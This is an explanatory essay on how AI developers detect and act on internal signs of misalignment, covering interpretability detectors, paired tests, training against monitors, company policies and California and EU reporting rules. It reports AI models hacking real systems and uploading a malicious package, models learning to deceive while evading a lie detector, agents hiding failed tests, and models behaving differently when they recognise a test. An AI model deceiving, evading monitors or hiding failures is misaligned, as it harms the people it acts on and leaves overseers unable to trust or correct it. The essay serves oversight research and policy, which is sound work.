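The public record probably omits some cases in which a finding led a developer to abandon or delay a model. Companies publish system cards for models they release, so a version that a developer abandoned because of a worrying feature might never appear in public. Several of the findings also concern early versions, which a developer can retrain without disclosing a delay.

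Developers have had some good reasons not to stop. In every case where Anthropic suppressed evaluation awareness, the resulting behaviour was mild or no worse than that of models already in use. The tools are also unreliable. When Anthropic tested auditors on a model with a deliberately hidden motive, those with the translator tool found the motive 12–15% of the time without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% for those without the tool. Even with the tool, auditors usually missed the motive, so an internal audit that finds no problem is weak evidence that the model has none.

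Time pressure is a less defensible reason. Apollo Research received its first version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026. It found no flagrant misalignment, but the model remarked so often on being tested that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial new experiments. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment and asked that nobody treat its testing as evidence either way. By 6 February, Anthropic had published the system card and begun correcting it.

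## Deciding how to act on signs of misalignment

A dermatologist who doubts a skin cancer model can remove the mole and send it to a laboratory, but no equivalent test can establish what a language model was trying to do. Apollo Research, for example, could not tell whether Claude Opus 4.6 behaved well in its tests only because it recognised them as tests. A developer that finds a worrying internal feature therefore has to decide on weaker evidence than a hospital would have.

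### Which clinical lessons carry over

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), as quoted in Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, defines a computation inside a model as misaligned if it could influence the output and if a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has written for the model. Under this definition, full understanding may require interpretability tools that do not exist yet. The definition is sensible, but nobody can use it today to determine which of a model's responses involve misalignment.

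Without that sorting, nobody can calculate a detector's sensitivity or specificity for misalignment that arose by accident. Researchers instead plant a motive in a model and ask auditors to find it, as Anthropic did with its translator tool. An accidental motive could be easier or harder to find than a planted one.

Testing at new sites is also less informative for a language model. A lesion network gives the same picture the same score in a study and in a clinic, but a language model may detect that it is in a study and respond differently. If five sets of tests look equally contrived, good results on all five provide little more evidence than a good result on one.

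Look-backs carry over well to misalignment, because they concern what a model did and developers often keep the transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a large look-back. During security tests, Claude models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and in July reported three cases in which a model had broken into other organisations' systems. In August, it found a fourth case in a set of transcripts that the search had missed.

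Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which a Claude model reviewed. The search found the same four cases and no others as serious, and Anthropic notified everyone affected. Finding all four known cases is reassuring, but a search that catches only half of such cases would still do so about 6% of the time.

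### Paired tests of a suspected motive

Researchers can partly make up for the missing reference test by suppressing internal features, as Anthropic did in its audit of Sonnet 4.5. If suppressing a feature changes behaviour clearly more than random edits do, that is causal evidence that the feature affects the behaviour, even if no one knows the model's motive.

This evidence has limits, though. The experiment edits a direction in the model's activity that a person has named, and a direction labelled "deception" may also carry information about fiction or about correcting an error. The edit can also leave the concept in place elsewhere in the model, as it did when Opus 4.6 stopped mentioning tests but still represented them. An edited model is in a state it might never reach in ordinary use, so its rate of misconduct is not a forecast of how often the deployed model will misbehave.

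Anthropic's alignment researchers raise a similar problem with audits. They say how much an alarming transcript matters depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use and whether the model would act the same way outside the audit. They also advise caution about their own frequency estimates, because they deliberately searched for failures.

Researchers can edit the transcript instead of the model's internals. In the worst of the four security cases, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not. Anthropic edited the transcript to make this evidence plainer and ran the model again. The model still took offensive actions, though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm.

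The test counts against the most innocent explanation, that the model acted only because it mistook the real internet for a simulation. It does not establish the model's motive, because the model may have given too much weight to the instructions for the exercise, or its statements about a simulation may have been a rationalisation. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a complaint from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin about a letter from Anthropic to Congress. According to Calvin, the letter said the incidents were best understood as the result of the configuration error and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from the letter.

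A developer can often act without resolving a dispute over a model's motive. A model that attacks real systems must be contained whatever its motive. The motive matters for predicting what the model will do in untested situations, where paired tests are weakest.

### When the detector becomes a training target

Suppose a developer finds an internal signal that rises when the model deceives a user. The obvious repair is to penalise the signal during training:

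loss = task error + λ × (detector's signal)

The model can lower this loss either by deceiving less or by deceiving in ways that the detector misses, and the formula rewards both equally. If training leads to the second, the model still deceives, but the developer can no longer rely on the detector that revealed the problem. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

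Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested the hazard on small open models, mostly one with 8 billion parameters. They built 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, the finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive answer denies it. They trained a logistic regression on 5% of the examples to recognise lies from activity in the model's middle layer.

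They then used this detector to help label the remaining examples for training. A truthful answer was worth 1, a lie that the detector caught was worth -1, and a lie that it missed was worth 2, because the simulated raters preferred lies they did not notice. If the detector catches a share p of lies, an average lie is worth

2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p

which is less than the truth once p exceeds one third. But training does not have to settle for average lies. If the model finds a kind of lie that the detector always misses, each one is worth 2.

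The outcome depended on how the researchers trained the model. When they had the model generate its own answers and reinforced the best-scoring ones, some models deceived in more than 85% of their answers while evading the detector. The same method produced honest models if the detector caught enough lies, or if a strong enough penalty kept the model close to its starting point. A second method, which trains the model on fixed pairs of answers and involves much less exploration, kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates.

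When the researchers let the false alarm rate rise from 0 to 25%, the share of lies caught rose from about 35% to 99.8%. In practice, each alarm would send an answer to a more careful and expensive reviewer, so a developer under pressure to save money would choose a low false alarm rate, which makes evasion more likely.

The experiment was designed to reward lying, so it does not show how often ordinary training would produce evasion. It was also mild in one respect, because the detector always read the activity of the original model, and the model in training could evade it only through its choice of answers. If the detector read the model in training instead, that model could also evade detection by changing its own internal activity.

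A detector can influence training without appearing in the loss. Cundy and Gleave point out that giving human raters a deception alarm has the same effect as their labelling scheme. Choosing between versions has a similar effect. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, all with the same fault, and the detector misses the fault in 10% of them. The chance that at least one version looks clean is

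1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%

and a developer that releases the cleanest-looking version will probably release a faulty one.

Developers have also trained against a monitor by accident. Many monitors read the model's written reasoning, so developers try to keep that reasoning from affecting rewards. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, Anthropic exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes, and this was at least the company's second such accident. Redwood argues that this considerably weakens confidence that the reasoning would reveal an intention to misbehave. A later summary on the brokerage site Webull puts the exposure for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at 2.7% or more, and says new controls are meant to keep it below 0.1%.

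Developers should keep some detectors out of training entirely, because a detector used to train a model cannot provide independent evidence that the training worked. A hospital should keep a test set that the developer never sees for the same reason. Ideally, a separate team builds the reserved detector from different examples, and the training team learns only whether the model passed. If the developer uses the detector's readings to guide a repair, they need a new detector afterward.

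### Ways to repair the model

Removing or correcting faulty training data carries the least risk of this kind, because the detector only flags suspicious records and the model gets no reward for a low reading. As far as outsiders can tell, this worked well enough for the Claude model that answered English messages in Russian. But the developer has to find the data, and a fault may have several sources. If the developer removes only the records that the detector flags, the bad records it misses will remain, so people should also search by subject and source.

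Steering during training is useful when the developer can name an unwanted trait but can't find all the data behind it. Researchers introduced persona vectors in 2025 for this kind of work. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that software can derive one from a plain description of a trait. The result is a direction h, like the one for rulers in an image network, and subtracting it while the model is in use suppresses the trait. To prevent the trait from developing, the developer does the reverse during training and adds it:

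a′ = a + λh

Suppose training on flawed data would push the model's activity along h from 0 to 3. If the developer adds 3 units of h during training, the model can fit the data without changing its weights to increase that activity. When training ends, the developer stops adding h, and the activity falls back to about 0. The procedure doesn't reward the model for hiding the trait, but it protects only against traits that someone has named, and it assumes that each one lies along a single direction.

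A developer can also block a concept during fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data). If h has length 1, the developer replaces the activity with

a′ = a − (a · h)h

so that the model has to fit the new data without that concept, then lifts the block afterwards. As with the image networks, the model may keep using the concept by another route, or the block may remove useful information too.

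Penalising the detector's signal directly takes little effort, needs no diagnosis of the cause, and can work. Cundy and Gleave cite a study in which using a probe for flattery to choose between answers made a model flatter people less. But their own results show that success depends on the detector's accuracy and on how freely the model explores, and a developer may not know the accuracy for a fault it did not plant. Developers should try this method last, and only with another detector in reserve.

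### What to settle before there is a finding

A developer with a release date will be tempted to explain a finding away, so it should settle four things beforehand.

A rise in one internal signal should start an investigation with a deadline. The release should pause if reviewers then find matching misconduct, if a paired test changes behaviour clearly more than random edits do, or if the investigation isn't finished in time.

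Someone outside the product team who has the technical means to stop the release should decide how to act on signs of misalignment. The developer should set pass marks for the tests of a repair and limit the number of repair attempts, since repeated attempts select for versions that happen to pass. It should also commit to publishing the sign of misalignment, the results before and after the repair, and any test the model failed.

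A hypothetical company is about to release a coding agent and has a detector for responses that hide a failed test from the user. On the same 10,000 past tasks, the detector flags 40 responses from the current model and 240 from the new one. Under its own rules, the company must investigate if the number of flagged responses doubles, so it starts an investigation.

1. Reviewers read all 240 flagged responses and find that 36 really did hide a failure, a positive predictive value of 15%. Most of the others concerned harmless kinds of hiding, such as masking a password on a screen. The reviewers also read 1,000 unflagged responses and find two more cases, which suggests about 20 among all 9,760. The detector's sensitivity is then about 36 out of 56, or 64%, though with only two cases to go on it could be anywhere from a third to nearly 100%.
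2. Researchers give the new model 500 tasks on which a test fails. It hides 10 failures normally, 2 with the detector's direction suppressed and 60 with it strengthened. With random directions it hides between 7 and 13. The direction influences the behaviour, and the head of safety stops the release.
3. The team looks for training records that strongly activate the direction. It finds 3,000 exercises in which an automatic grader gave full marks to tidy reports that left out failed tests. The tidy report was a spurious cue for good work, and the grader had fallen for it.
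4. The team corrects the grades and retrains from a version saved before those exercises. It does not use the detector in grading.
5. The repaired model gets 2,000 new tasks with a failing test. The pass mark is four hidden failures at most, which would give 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.5%. The old rate of 2% would produce about 40. The model hides three and passes.
6. A separate team runs the reserved detector. Before the repair, it flagged 150 of the 10,000 past tasks. Now it flags 90, compared with 30 for the current model. Most of the 90 are long jobs in which the agent hands work to copies of itself, and reviewers find hidden failures in 20 of them.

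The new tasks were all short and for a single agent, so the repair passed a test that did not cover the remaining fault. The head of safety could delay again, but in this case the company releases the model with delegation switched off and keeps the old model for long jobs. It publishes both detectors' results and the reason for the restriction. It has to build another reserved detector before it tries another repair.

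If the company had penalised the first detector's signal in step 4, alarms might have fallen from 240 to 40 within days, and the company would have had little reason to look at the grader.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic do now

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers several of these points. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes the policy in detail. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. An internal safety group can examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI foundation's board oversees them. If the evidence is insufficient, the company may stop training or withhold the model.

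OpenAI investigates any safeguard failure, whether or not it caused harm, and discloses it outside the company when possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and if people disagree, the safety group decides. An internal finding could therefore be disclosed even if no one was harmed, although the company has wide discretion over what counts as "appropriate".

The policy is most specific about conduct that a computer can log. If a model in training reaches the internet, the system stops the job automatically. OpenAI tightened this safeguard after an agent sent questions to an outside chatbot on 20 September. Monitoring detected it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. OpenAI can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It is harder to write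 a rule for a rise in a deception feature, because someone has to interpret the rise before ordering a halt.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, proposes that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. This would put the burden of proof on the developer. An unexplained internal signal would then be a gap in the argument for continuing, even if nobody had proved that the model was dangerous.

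Calvin complains that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Mowshowitz, in his commentary on the risk report, argues that companies should honour a threshold even when they think a particular case shouldn't count, because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons not to count it.

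Both arguments are partly valid for internal signals. A feature found in one model may not exist in the next, so a fixed number can quickly become meaningless. But the procedure can stay the same even if the number changes, and a company could agree to apply any looser rule only from the next model onwards.

Outsiders have had limited means of checking these judgements. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low in July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the claim was probably right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and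 were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The reviewers had read the internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only the public report would have been too reassured. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither.

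Two weeks later, Anthropic used its right to redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers a different subject, states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR's terms allowed it to disclose the removal. A company may have good reasons to keep a technique secret, but readers should at least be told that evidence is missing and whether the conclusions depend on it.

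OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a closer arrangement, in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire work on site under agreed rules for disputes and publication. This matters more for findings about a model's internals than for most others, because outsiders can't repeat a paired test on a model's features without direct access to the model.

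Companies may also have to correct what they have told the public. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic discovered that its February risk report had overlooked a gap in its safeguards, and changed that report's rating from "very low" to "low". Companies should also correct an old safety claim when an internal finding undermines it, since other people may have relied on that claim.

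### Whether a developer must report an internal finding

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the technology site TensorFeed. In the EU, developers of general-purpose models can voluntarily follow a code of practice to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act.

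The California law, as signed, defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts even if nobody is hurt, but the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer has 15 days to report an incident to the state's emergency services office. The EU's definition of a serious incident depends on harm, such as a death or serious damage to infrastructure, and the code adds serious security breaches.

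| Event | California | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| A deception feature is active in a test, but the model behaves well | No incident report | No incident report |
| A model deceives its developer to escape monitoring during ordinary work, and nobody is hurt | Report if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe | Probably no incident report, unless it involves a serious security breach |
| A model copies its own weights to an outside computer | Report if it used deception and the risk is materially higher | Report within 5 days |
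| A person dies because the developer lost control of a model | Report within 15 days | Report within 10 days |

Developers therefore do not have to report an internal finding through either incident channel if no incident has occurred, but they may have to disclose it elsewhere. Developers that sign the EU code must update their report to the regulator on a model's risks if they have reason to think that their case for the model's safety no longer holds. The largest developers in California must send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about such risk. A company that confirmed a dangerous feature but kept calling the risk very low could break that rule.

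These duties depend on the developer's own judgement that a finding matters. OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework in May explaining how it intends to comply with both sets of rules. It covers OpenAI's released models and, only in some cases, models used inside the company, where the concern is that a model might circumvent oversight. Most interpretability work on a new model happens before release, so it matters which internal models count. Medical device makers in the EU have a broader duty, because they must report a fault that might have led to a death.

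### The case against acting on weak evidence

Internal signals produce many false alarms. If a developer tracks 500 features in each new version of a model, and each has a 1% chance of rising sharply for a harmless reason, every version will set off about five false alarms. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release for two weeks and held back its largest planned run. That pause followed a real break-in by OpenAI's models into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pausing that long for each of five false alarms would take ten weeks, during which users would go without any safety improvements in the new version.

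Estimating the chance of a fault helps to match the response to the evidence. Suppose 2% of new versions have a serious fault, and a detector flags 60% of faulty versions and 5% of sound ones. Among 1,000 versions, it flags 12 of the 20 faulty ones and 49 of the 980 sound ones, so a flagged version has a 20% chance of being faulty. That is too low to justify abandoning the model but far too high to ignore. If a paired test is then positive for 70% of faulty versions and 10% of sound ones, about 8 faulty and 5 sound versions are positive on both tests, and the chance rises to 63%. It would be lower if both tests relied on the same misnamed feature, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

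A few days of checking is therefore a reasonable response to the first alarm, and a halt is reasonable after the second. Stronger precautions are justified if the possible harm is irreversible. A developer can roll back a chatbot that flatters people, but it may be unable to recover a model that has copied itself elsewhere, so a 20% chance that a model would do this would justify keeping it contained while the checks continue.

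The effect on incentives is a more serious objection. If every unexplained feature delays a release, a company that looks inside its models will lose time to a rival that doesn't, and the easiest way to comply is to stop looking. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic's August report with revealing alarming information that the company did not have to disclose. A company that gets only public criticism for such disclosures may disclose less next time.

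Even a mild penalty for finding signs of misalignment favours companies that never look for them. A better rule would require every developer of a leading model to carry out a minimum internal audit before release and treat a missing audit at least as severely as a worrying result.
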